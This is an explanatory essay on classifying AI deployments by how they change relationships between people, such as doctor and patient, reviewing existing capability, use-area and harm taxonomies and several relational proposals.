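# Classifying AI systems by their effects on relationships between people

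## What it means to classify AI by its effect on relationships

Classification schemes for artificial intelligence (AI) group systems so that companies, regulators and researchers can treat similar systems alike. Most schemes group systems by what they can do, the field in which people use them, or the harm they may cause to individuals. Schemes could also group systems by how they affect relationships between people, such as those between a doctor and a patient or a teacher and a student.

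### One model, four deployments

The same language model, the kind of AI that produces text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, can affect the relationship between a doctor and a patient in different ways. It might write up the doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, or give the patient a second opinion at home that evening on what the doctor said. It might draft replies to the patient's messages for the doctor to read, change if necessary, and send, or it might answer the patient directly, without the doctor ever seeing the question.

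All four uses exist. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a set of hospital products that all ran on its GPT-5.2 models. Hospital staff could use them to draft discharge summaries, letters and patient instructions, and other firms were building tools on OpenAI's models to document consultations and schedule appointments (OpenAI, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where clinicians use a different model inside the patient record, mostly to summarise files, look things up and draft notes. *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) describes patients bringing ChatGPT's diagnoses and questions to their appointments, and *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) covers a tool that drafts clinicians' replies.

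AI that answers before a person does is spreading too. The Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent to the nurse triage line, where nurses judge how urgent a call is, at all eight sites. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going straight to a nurse fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) went further, announcing a pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

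A capability classification sorts AI systems by what they can do, or by a proxy such as the computing power used to train them. By that measure, the imaginary clinic has one system, because the model has the same test scores and the same tendency to occasionally invent a drug interaction no matter who uses it. Sorting by field does not separate the four uses either, since all of them are healthcare.

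A relational classification sorts AI deployments by how they change a relationship between people, which gives four categories in the clinic. When AI takes notes, the patient keeps the same doctor, who may look up from the keyboard more but may also remember less. An AI second opinion gives the patient a competing adviser, possibly without the doctor's knowledge. When AI drafts the doctor's replies, a kind sentence may no longer show that the doctor took a moment to be kind, since the doctor may only have left it in the draft. When AI answers alone, the patient receives some care without a doctor. These effects are possibilities, and each needs its own evidence.

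A deployment here means one AI system in one use among particular people, and a single model can have many deployments. A developer who makes the model more accurate improves all four uses, but a clinic that adds a line telling patients an AI drafted the message changes only the drafted replies.

*In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates AI that helps patients and clinicians understand each other from AI that answers in the clinician's place. The paper's system, CLEAR, lets a patient restate a doctor's instructions in simpler words and draft questions that felt too basic to ask during the appointment. The doctor gets a short summary of what is still unclear and addresses it. Replies that AI drafts for doctors to send to patients are harder to classify. The doctor still decides what to send, but the model writes in the doctor's voice, which the mediator described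 in the paper is not supposed to do. A doctor with many messages to answer may also start sending drafts unread, in which case the AI is answering the patient under the doctor's name.

Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, argue that an AI's position in a care relationship may matter more than its capability. They write about end-of-life planning and peer support in mental health, where there is often no correct answer. For a prescription renewal, getting the dose right surely matters more than the AI's position in the relationship.

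An AI system's position in a relationship also differs from its effect on that relationship. Anyone who looks at the clinic's software can tell who uses the model and who reads its output, but finding out whether patients end up trusting the doctor less takes measurement, and the answer may differ between two patients of the same doctor. A relational classification is supposed to sort systems by effect. In practice it would often have to sort them by position, so its accuracy would depend largely on whether position predicts effect.

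### Why expert relationships are the test case

If AI changes relationships in ways worth recording, the change should show up between professionals and clients, such as doctors and patients, lawyers and clients, or teachers and students. The client knows less than the professional and often cannot tell good work from bad, even afterwards. A patient whose back still hurts after an operation does not know whether the surgeon made a mistake, the operation could never have helped, or the pain persisted despite a suitable operation done well.

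The client is also vulnerable. Hatherley (2020) observes in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that a sick patient has little choice but to trust somebody. An unscrupulous doctor could exploit this to sell expensive treatment that does no good. Erickson (2026) uses this case in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* to explain why societies impose duties on such experts and penalize breaches.

A professional's skill and duties both protect the client. Clients rely heavily on the duties because they can rarely check the skill. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) traces patients' trust to the standards and ethics of the profession, which helps explain why a patient will undress for a doctor she has just met. AI may increase the skill available to the client while leaving the duties unchanged or making it unclear who has them. Capability tests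 help assess the skill but reveal little about the duties.

Testing the scheme on professional relationships makes a change in a duty easier to spot, because these relationships come with licences, records and written codes. Most friendships and families have nothing of the kind, so a scheme that works for doctors may be useless for them.

### Trust, reliance, dependence and duty

Everyday speech runs several of these ideas together, and arguments about AI and "trust" suffer for it.

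Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on the clock. They don't have to be certain it will work. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, describes relying on something as planning on its happening, and people plan on things they have doubts about. If the clock fails, its owner is late and annoyed but has not been betrayed.

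Trust is reliance on someone whom one expects to care about one's interests or to answer for the outcome, so that failure can be a betrayal. Hatherley illustrates this with two cases. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but does not trust her, and she would not wrong the burglar by staying home sick. A man in chronic pain who goes to his doctor of fifteen years, confident that she will help, both relies on her and trusts her.

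Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include goodwill, a moral commitment, and an interest in keeping the relationship going. Not every failure of trust is a betrayal. A neighbour who forgets to water the plants, for example, has only let somebody down. Annette Baier, whose work started much of this discussion, wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most later writers for leaving out the second possibility.

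Philosophers also argue that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. A patient can trust a doctor's diagnosis but not the doctor's promise to ring back by Friday. They argue too that trust involves leaving the other person some discretion, so past a certain point, the more we monitor people, the less we trust them. A patient who uses a chatbot to check everything the doctor says may still rely on that doctor for treatment, but seems to trust the doctor less than before.

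Dependence means needing another person or system for something one cannot easily get or do otherwise. A villager with one bus a day depends on the bus, whatever she thinks of the company that runs it. Someone with an alarm clock relies on it without depending on it if a phone in the next room could wake them instead. Dependence can also run in the opposite direction from trust. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), an interview study of Muslim families in Bangladesh, describes older people whose younger relatives trust them for moral and religious guidance, and who depend on those relatives to spot online scams.

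A duty is something one person owes another because of a promise, a role or a law, and it does not get stronger or weaker as feelings change. Someone who borrows a bicycle has a duty to return it, even if the owner has forgotten the loan.

A fiduciary duty is a stricter, legal duty to put another person's interests first, and it falls on someone in a position to take advantage of that person. It requires loyalty, which rules out profiting at the other person's expense without consent. A guardian who looks after a child's savings, for example, may not quietly lend them to himself, but one who makes an honest mistake has not been disloyal. Erickson's list of people with such duties includes doctors, lawyers, investment advisers, company officers and parents. Teachers are not on it, a reminder that unequal knowledge alone does not determine what the law requires.

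Reliance, trust, dependence and obligation can change separately. For example, a doctor has adjusted a thyroid patient's dose for years, and the clinic then brings in an AI service that reads her blood results more accurately than he does. She justifiably relies on the service. She trusts the doctor less, perhaps because he now seems to just repeat its results. She still depends on him as much as before, since nobody else will sign her prescription, and his obligations to her haven't changed.

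There is no single answer to whether the service has been good for the relationship, and a scheme that labeled the deployment "positive" or "negative" would hide at least one of these changes.

Rules can also change without changing how people feel. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements for its pilot and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A patient whose tablets arrive on time may not notice that the rules have changed.

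These effects are separate but connected. Hatherley notes that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, admit embarrassing things and keep taking their medicine, so a loss of trust can eventually keep a patient from benefiting from good advice. The distinctions above do not depend on Hatherley's further view that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

### Relationships with an AI, and relationships an AI alters

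All four uses in the clinic are examples of intermediating AI, which stands between two people who have a relationship by informing one about the other, carrying their messages or doing part of what one does for the other. Here, the two people are the doctor and the patient.

A person's relationship with an AI is a separate subject from an AI's effects on relationships between people. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every night may have a relationship with it, if that is the right word, and whether it does him good mostly concerns him and the chatbot. It starts to concern his relationships with other people if he stops calling his sister. Erickson's main proposal is also about the relationship between user and AI, since it would extend something like fiduciary duty to chatbots that act as advisers, or to the companies behind them, for the user's benefit.

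An AI can change a relationship even if only one person in it uses the AI. *Who Guides Whom?* describes a mother who asked ChatGPT what to do after her son's teacher called him inattentive. It suggested spending more time with him and telling him stories, and she did.

The number of relationships also matters. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, describe two possibilities. AI may turn the doctor-patient pair into a group of three, as when doctor and patient go over the same output together. Or it may produce two new pairs, the doctor with one AI and the patient with another, so that doctor and patient meet with advice the other has not seen. Both arrangements could use the same models.

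### What a taxonomy is for

People build taxonomies of AI to find risks, to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, and to choose rules. Classifying AI by its effect on relationships is useful only if it helps with at least one of these tasks.

Classifying AI by its effect on relationships might make a difference in a clinic. Someone checking a model's capabilities should look for invented drug interactions and dangerous advice, but that check wouldn't lead them to ask whether patients believe their doctor wrote the AI-drafted replies. If notes contain an error, the doctor who signed them is the obvious first person to hold responsible, but a doctor may never learn that a patient dropped a treatment on a chatbot's advice. Disclosure rules would differ too, since a notice that "an AI helped to write this" makes sense on a drafted reply but would be absurd on a second opinion that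 the patient asked an AI to give.

Classifying deployments rather than models has considerable drawbacks, though. A small number of companies train the leading models, and a regulator can test a model before its release. There are far more deployments. OpenAI alone counts thousands of organisations that have set up its models to handle health data under American privacy law, and each may use them in several ways. Effects on relationships may take months to appear, by which time the software has changed. With so many entries that keep changing, the scheme may fail to produce a usable classification.

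Simpler categories might also make most of the same distinctions. A scheme could record only who uses the AI and whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This would group the notes with the drafted replies, and the second opinion with the AI that answers alone. But it would miss two facts about the relationship between patient and doctor. Patients read the replies, but not the notes, as their doctor's own words, and a patient with a second opinion still has the doctor's first one. It is unclear whether such facts matter enough, and are consistent enough across deployments, to include in the classification of AI alongside capability, field of use and harm to individuals.

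## How existing schemes sort AI systems and risks

According to a review in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), researchers, companies and governments have written dozens of schemes for sorting AI risks. They have also written schemes for sorting AI systems themselves. The leading schemes use four criteria: what a system can do, where people use it, what features it has, and what harm it causes. Some researchers have proposed sorting by relationship instead, but companies and regulators mostly use the older four criteria, so a relational classification is worth using only if it records something they miss.

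### Sorting by capability

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems separately on capability and breadth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can. A Competent system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of those adults, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Below these levels, an Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person, or a little better. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman in one narrow field, and ChatGPT as general but Emerging.

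The paper's second scale ranks AI systems by how much people let them do on their own, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to autonomous agent. Each level comes with risks. For example, people may trust a consultant too much or grow attached to a collaborator. Higher levels bring risks to whole societies, such as mass unemployment. Changes in the relationship between two people fall between effects on individuals and effects on societies, and neither of the paper's scales has a level for them.

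AI companies use capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In these documents, a company explains how it will manage the risks of more capable models, usually by naming dangerous capabilities, testing for them and setting safeguards for each level of capability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI uses it to prepare for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework later that year. This is closer to relationships, but Google DeepMind's concern is a model that shifts many people's beliefs in high-stakes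 settings.

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not deserve the label, and the European Commission can apply the label to a smaller model on other grounds, including how many businesses and people use it. A model's classification is the same in all four of the clinic's uses.

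### Sorting by area of use

The AI Act also sorts uses, which it divides into four tiers. It bans the top tier, a short list of practices such as social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools. High-risk uses are legal but carry duties, including risk management, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The third tier carries transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious. In the clinic, this duty applies when the AI answers patients alone, but not when a doctor approves and sends the reply. All other uses are minimal-risk and carry almost no duties.

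Education, justice and health show how fine the sorting gets:

- **Education.** AI is high-risk if it decides who gets a place, grades students, sets the level of education someone will receive, or watches for cheating in exams. A tutoring program that explains fractions and assesses nobody is not on the list.
- **Justice.** AI that helps a judge research the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk. AI that helps a lawyer do the same research is not.
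- **Health.** The list covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, AI that prices health insurance, and AI for emergency triage. Diagnostic software gets in by another route: it is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to check before sale.

The Act puts the same legal research tool in different tiers depending on whether a judge or a lawyer uses it, presumably because a judge can impose a decision on people who never chose that judge. The tier therefore doesn't depend only on the field. The tool's effect on a client's trust in the lawyer doesn't change the tier.

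The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Schools and hospitals have longer to comply, but the listed areas stay the same.

### Sorting by system features

In 2022, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a framework that classifies AI systems along five dimensions. People and Planet covers who uses the system, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out, and how it affects their rights and well-being. Economic Context covers the industry, the business function and the scale of use. The Data and Input dimension and the AI Model dimension cover the technical side. Task and Output covers what the system does, such as recognising, forecasting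 or personalising, and how autonomously it acts.

The OECD framework produces a profile rather than a tier, and two hospitals using the same model could fill it in differently. Of the schemes described so far, it comes closest to sorting deployments. It has separate entries for users and affected people, so a doctor and a patient would both appear, but it has no entry for the relationship between them. An assessor could mention that relationship under well-being, since the OECD's broader work on well-being includes social connections, but would have to think of doing so without being prompted.

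### Sorting by harm

Schemes that classify harms look more promising, because damage to a relationship is a kind of harm. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sort 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and a combined area for automation, unequal access and environmental damage.

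The harms in the human-computer interaction category come from users who trust the model too much or treat it as human, although its name suggests that it would also cover relationships between people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reproduces a version of the category's definition that covers applications which "directly engage a user", but a patient whose doctor consults an AI after the appointment never engages with it.

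Some of the examples involve harms between people. In one invented exchange, a user asks what to do about constant fights with their wife, and the model cites a made-up study in favour of "physical escalation". This answer endangers the wife, who never used the model. Weidinger and colleagues file it under misinformation, along with a wrong answer about which side of the road people in the UK drive on. In another example, which they file under malicious use, the model writes a scam email in the voice of a family member that exploits trust between relatives. Both placements make sense in a scheme that sorts harms by their causes, since the remedy for a false answer is much the same whoever suffers from it. But the scheme also separates harms to relationships into different areas. Weidinger and colleagues later revised the taxonomy. *Not My Voice!* (2024) lists six areas in the new version,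 with "human autonomy and integrity harms" in place of human-computer interaction.

*Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to making relationships a category. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts harms into five themes. One of them, interpersonal harms, covers technology whose features "adversely shape relations between people and communities". The other four are representational harms, which reinforce demeaning beliefs about social groups; allocative harms, which deny people resources or opportunities; quality-of-service harms, which arise when a system works worse for some groups than others; and social system harms, which affect whole societies.

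Most of the theme does not fit that definition. Its four sub-types are loss of agency, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations. Violence often involves two people with a shared history, as when a woman discovered after a break-up that someone else was connected to her car through its app. The other three mostly cover what happens to one person, such as profiling, emotional distress or unwanted inferences from personal data.

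In one example in the theme, a loan app messaged a borrower's friends and family to say that the borrower had not repaid, and the borrower lost friends, fell out with relatives and lost a job. Shelby and colleagues classify this as diminished health and well-being. They list "deteriorating social bonds" separately, among cultural harms, but their discussion of those harms does not cover it.

Their account of the method suggests a reason. Researchers already largely agreed on what representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms were, but the interpersonal theme took shape only as the team sorted its material, so it may have collected harms to individuals that fit nowhere else. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) has the same mismatch. It defines "inter & intra-personal harms" by damage to relationships, but its examples are privacy violations and brigading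 (a crowd ganging up on someone online).

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. A separate causal classification records whether a person or an AI caused each risk, whether they did so on purpose, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

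On the live website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, domain 5 covers "problematic relationships between humans and AI systems". It mentions relationships between people only at the end of the definition of subdomain 5.1, on overreliance and unsafe use, which says that overreliance can "weaken social ties". The paper's notes explain that this might happen if people come to prefer the company of AIs and withdraw from one another. Subdomain 6.2, on inequality and declining job quality, mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". This is dependence between people, or at least between people and firms, but it is one item in a definition mostly about automation and inequality.

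Details like these tend to be lost when other researchers reuse the list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions. It used the MIT subdomains to define the risks that 272 experts assessed. They could give overreliance and unsafe use a high or low priority, but had no separate entry for weakened social ties. Slattery and colleagues developed the MIT domains by adapting the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, which already treated human-computer interaction as a matter of users and their trust in machines.

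The *International AI Safety Report* is the most official of the harm schemes, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and systemic risks (to the labour market and human autonomy). The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out several subjects covered the year before, including bias and privacy. Its section on human autonomy includes a box on AI companions, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites. This is the nearest match to effects on relationships between people, but it again concerns a person and an AI.

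### One case in every scheme

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI that makes their diagnoses more accurate. The doctors use it properly and their patients get better care, but the patients find out about the AI and start to trust their doctors less. Experiments would have to show whether real patients react this way. If they do, a scheme that covers effects on relationships should have a category for this effect.

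| Scheme | Where the case lands | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Nowhere | The levels rate the AI's performance, which is good |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Nowhere | The harm is far too small |
| AI Act compute threshold | Nowhere | Training compute is the same whatever patients think |
| AI Act tiers | High-risk, if the AI is a medical device that needs an outside check | It would land there even if trust rose |
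| OECD framework | Perhaps under well-being | No entry for the relationship |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Nowhere; human-computer interaction is nearest | The patients are not users, and their trust falls |
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harms | Fits the definition but none of the four sub-types |
| *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* | Inter- and intra-personal harms | Fits the definition but resembles neither example |
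| Slattery and colleagues | Partly in several subdomains | No subdomain covers trust between people |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nowhere; human autonomy is nearest | Patients may keep as much control as before |

Many harm categories start from a fault or an abuse, such as bias, a leak, a false answer or a criminal user, which makes them hard to apply when the AI works as intended. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more heavily, but the harm they describe still comes from its wrong answers. In the hospital example, trust could fall even if the AI never made a mistake.

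Several of the MIT subdomains partly match this case. Under 6.3, AI may lead to "reduced appreciation for human skills", which is perhaps the best fit, although the definition is mainly about creative and knowledge industries. Under 7.4, AI that nobody can explain may cause mistrust. That fits a patient who is uneasy because the doctor cannot say where a diagnosis came from, but not one who simply concludes that the doctor is no longer the expert. Under 5.1, social ties weaken because people prefer AI company, but these patients may not want to talk to an AI at all. Two careful people could file the case differently, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users of their categories agree. The case fits the causal classification as an unintended effect that arises after deployment from people and AI together, but so do many risks unrelated to trust.

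Someone may still have named the problem. Slattery and colleagues left out taxonomies that cover a single sector, so they would have excluded a list of AI risks in medicine even if it had an entry for trust in doctors. Their database also holds far more detail than the 24 subdomains, and one of its 1,725 entries could be about professional trust.

The AI Act could cover some harm to relationships indirectly. Makers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to health, and patients who distrust their doctors may put off treatment, so a conscientious manufacturer could count lost trust as a health risk. But this would record only the possible medical consequence, and would leave out a patient who trusted the doctor less but kept every appointment.

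The case also may not belong in a harm scheme. A patient who learns that the AI catches tumours the doctor would have missed has a decent reason to rely less on the doctor's unaided judgement. If the patient also stops believing that the doctor cares, something seems to have gone wrong. Harm schemes have no neutral way to record that a relationship has changed, so whoever fills them in must first decide whether the change is bad.

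### What Reddit users report

The evidence a taxonomy draws on also limits what it can contain. *Safety Nudges* (2026) categorizes problems that appear in a single chatbot conversation and deliberately excludes consequences that one conversation cannot establish. Three people tried the categories on 100 real conversations and used "other" for only four of the 111 problems they marked. The categories therefore cover the problems in a transcript well, but a transcript would not show effects that appear later, such as a patient doubting a doctor weeks after the conversation.

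People complaining online can write about anyone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found 575,000 about harm from AI. It left out comments because its data had only some of them. The model pulled short topics out of each post, merged similar ones, and arranged the most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. No expert taxonomy guided this step, so it could reveal any harms to relationships that experts had overlooked.

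Grief over lost or altered AI companions has its own subcategory, with about 8,500 posts. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in the expert taxonomies they reviewed. Posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. This harm is also between a person and an AI rather than between people.

The posts describe harms between people, but the taxonomy classifies them under other headings. Some users complained that third parties, including medical professionals, had entered their personal data into AI tools without consent. A medical professional who does this breaches a duty of confidentiality to the patient, but the taxonomy puts it under exposure of personal information, along with data leaks from faulty software. Employees described executives who ordered them to use AI without understanding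 it and left them to cope with the results. Rowe and colleagues write of growing divides between frontline workers and leadership, but these posts are classified under misleading AI capabilities and vendor hype. The category closest to describing a relationship covers gig workers, such as delivery drivers, and the platforms whose algorithms set their pay and can cut off their access. It is the largest group under algorithmic bias, with about 34,000 posts.

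No subcategory covers patients who trust their doctors less because of accurate AI. The complaints about medical data come closest, but they are about what the clinician did with the data, regardless of how accurate the tool was.

The instructions to the language model may explain part of this. Rowe and colleagues told it to define each subcategory partly by its mechanism, meaning the technical failure or other condition that causes the harm. A rift between staff and managers is then classified under its cause, in this case hype. The model also worked from only the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 merged topics, so rarer complaints could have been excluded. And Reddit's users, who are disproportionately young, male and American, poorly represent the people who see doctors most. Someone who has lost a little confidence in a doctor may never think of it as an AI harm, let alone post about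 it.

The taxonomy therefore cannot show whether people rarely report harms to relationships or its categories hide them, but the underlying data might. Rowe and colleagues plan to release summaries of all 575,000 posts, with labels for who used the AI and whom it harmed. Where those are different people, a researcher could re-sort the posts by how the two know each other. The labels for who used the AI would need improving first, because reviewers who checked a sample of 12 found only eight correct.

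## Proposals that sort AI by relationship

Several groups of researchers have proposed sorting AI by relationship, and legal scholars have suggested borrowing rules from professional duties and family law. Most proposals are about the relationship between a user and an AI, such as a chatbot that acts as a tutor or a girlfriend. Few were designed for an AI that mediates between two people, such as a doctor and a patient.

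### Care, transaction, hierarchy and mating

A parent who could easily feed a hungry child and doesn't is a bad parent. A restaurant owner who turns away a hungry person who can't pay gets a milder judgement, or none. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, use this contrast to show that people judge the same behaviour by the relationship it occurs in. They explain the difference with four "cooperative functions" that a relationship can serve:

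- **Care** means meeting another person's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- **Transaction** means trading benefits and keeping count, so that both sides get a fair deal.
- **Hierarchy** means that one person has authority over the other, ideally in a way that helps both.
- **Mating** covers sex, romance and having children.

In each kind of relationship, people want or reject four functions (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating) to varying degrees. These expectations are called relational norms, and together they make up the relationship's profile. Americans expect a great deal of care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. They expect less care between a boss and an employee, and more transaction and hierarchy.

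These profiles help predict people's moral judgements. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors, describes the earlier research. Researchers measured the profiles in a sample of Americans and used them to predict judgements outside the original data. For example, people judged it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships with more hierarchy, and worse to ignore someone's emotional needs in relationships with more care. The profiles predicted such judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

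Earp and colleagues classify an AI system by the human relationship it imitates. When a lonely user confides in a chatbot, politely declining to discuss personal matters is reasonable for a maths tutor but a serious fault in a mental health screening app.

The placement then guides the choice of safeguards. A tutor for young children involves care and hierarchy, so regulators should worry about dependence and emotional development. A system for adult learners is closer to a transaction, so transparency and fair access matter more. The EU's AI Act does not draw this distinction. Earp and colleagues want regulators to consider the relationship as well as the field of use. They suggest that companies could be required to state publicly which role a system is meant to fill, and that regular surveys could show whether users see it that way.

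An AI system's stated role may change once people use it, though. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it for emotional support, so that a product sold as a tutor becomes something closer to a friend. Surveys might detect this change, but they could miss changes in a general-purpose assistant, which could switch roles several times in an afternoon.

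Earp and colleagues also point out that a company stands behind most AI systems. They compare this with parents who hire a nanny to care for their child. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will try to prepare the child for the change. A company that alters or withdraws an AI has no such built-in concern for its users, and may do whatever is most profitable.

Changes in relationships between people come up mainly as side effects. A very caring AI tutor may change how a child gets on with her parents, and people who get instant help from AI may lose patience with human helpers. The evidence that Earp and colleagues cite is thin and mixed. In one early study, people's expectations of immediate help carried over from AI agents to human agents. In another, from 2019, politeness towards digital assistants made no difference to politeness towards people.

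The four functions could also describe the relationship between doctor and patient directly, although Earp and colleagues do not use them this way. They observe that human attention is scarce, so giving it to someone is a sign of care. A reply drafted by AI takes less of the doctor's attention and might therefore weaken care between doctor and patient. A second opinion from AI at home might weaken hierarchy. To find out, researchers would have to measure what patients expect of their doctors before and after the AI arrives. They would also have to allow for the shift from "doctor knows best" towards shared decisions, which began decades before chatbots.

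### What 432 Americans expect of an AI partner

If people expected the same of an AI teacher as of a human one, regulators could reuse the human profiles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested whether people's expectations match in this way. They asked 432 US adults to imagine a world ten years in the future and consider seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, each relationship was between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each side should, or should not, behave in line with each of the four functions.

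The human profiles did not carry over well to relationships with AI. Participants strongly endorsed care between human friends and romantic partners, but often resisted it when one of the pair was an AI. They also resisted mating in these pairs. In nearly every relationship, they wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human had the junior role. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher.

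Some expectations hardly changed. Participants rejected romance between teacher and student whether or not the teacher was an AI. Reinecke and colleagues compared the ratings with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It was 0.08 for teacher-student romance, so the share of participants who gave any particular rating or a lower one differed by at most eight percentage points. It was 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the expectations were the same.

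Every function and every relationship matched only in part. A regulator who classified an AI teacher under "teacher and student" would be right about the ban on romance but wrong about the teacher's authority. Each AI role would need its own measured profile, which is much more work than borrowing the profile of a human relationship.

The survey is limited because nobody has had a superintelligent colleague. Someone who is happy to follow a navigation app might still object to taking orders from a machine more intelligent than any human, and answers about an imagined future may reflect films as much as experience. The survey also compares human pairs with human-AI pairs, but leaves out human pairs with an AI between them. Researchers could use the same method to study these, for example by asking what a student expects of a human teacher who marks essays with AI and comparing the answers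 with those about a teacher who marks them alone. Reinecke and Earp raise a related possibility, that people will begin to expect humans in some roles to behave more like AI.

### How technology changes relationships

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) starts with the change in the relationship rather than the machine. It lists six ways technology alters what people believe and do about right and wrong. Three concern relationships, two concern decisions, and one concerns perception.

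Technology can create new relationships. Transport and telephones connected people with others far beyond their village, and AI may, more controversially, provide non-human partners.

Technology can change the burdens and expectations within a relationship. On one account, washing machines and ready meals freed women from housework, which allowed them to have careers and later led people to expect it of them. On another, washing machines led families to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more laundry. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts, because expectations at home changed in both.

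Technology can also shift the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car sales before and after customers could buy over the internet and the phone. In the old showroom, customers knew little about the cars, could not easily compare prices, and found it hard to leave. Salespeople often lied to them and faked urgency. Once customers could compare dealers and hang up, salespeople became more honest. A patient who arrives with an AI's opinion may gain some of the same power, although leaving a surgeon is harder than leaving a car dealer.

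This account suits relationships between people better than the four functions do, because the internet can change how the car buyer and the salesman deal with each other even if neither treats it as a partner. The account is also neutral, since Danaher and Sætra describe changes in people's moral beliefs and habits without judging whether they are improvements. Harm schemes were hard to apply to the hospital whose accurate AI led patients to trust their doctors less, because someone first had to decide whether the change was bad. With this account, an assessor could record that patients now expect something different of their doctors and judge the change later.

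The account is unfinished as a classification, though. It lists mechanisms, but one technology can work through several of them, and Danaher and Sætra give no rule for deciding which effect matters most. In the clinic, drafted replies might lead patients to expect faster answers, a second opinion might shift power towards the patient, and an AI that answers alone might do both while also creating a new relationship. The list also omits trust, and assigning a technology to a mechanism does not establish any test or duty.

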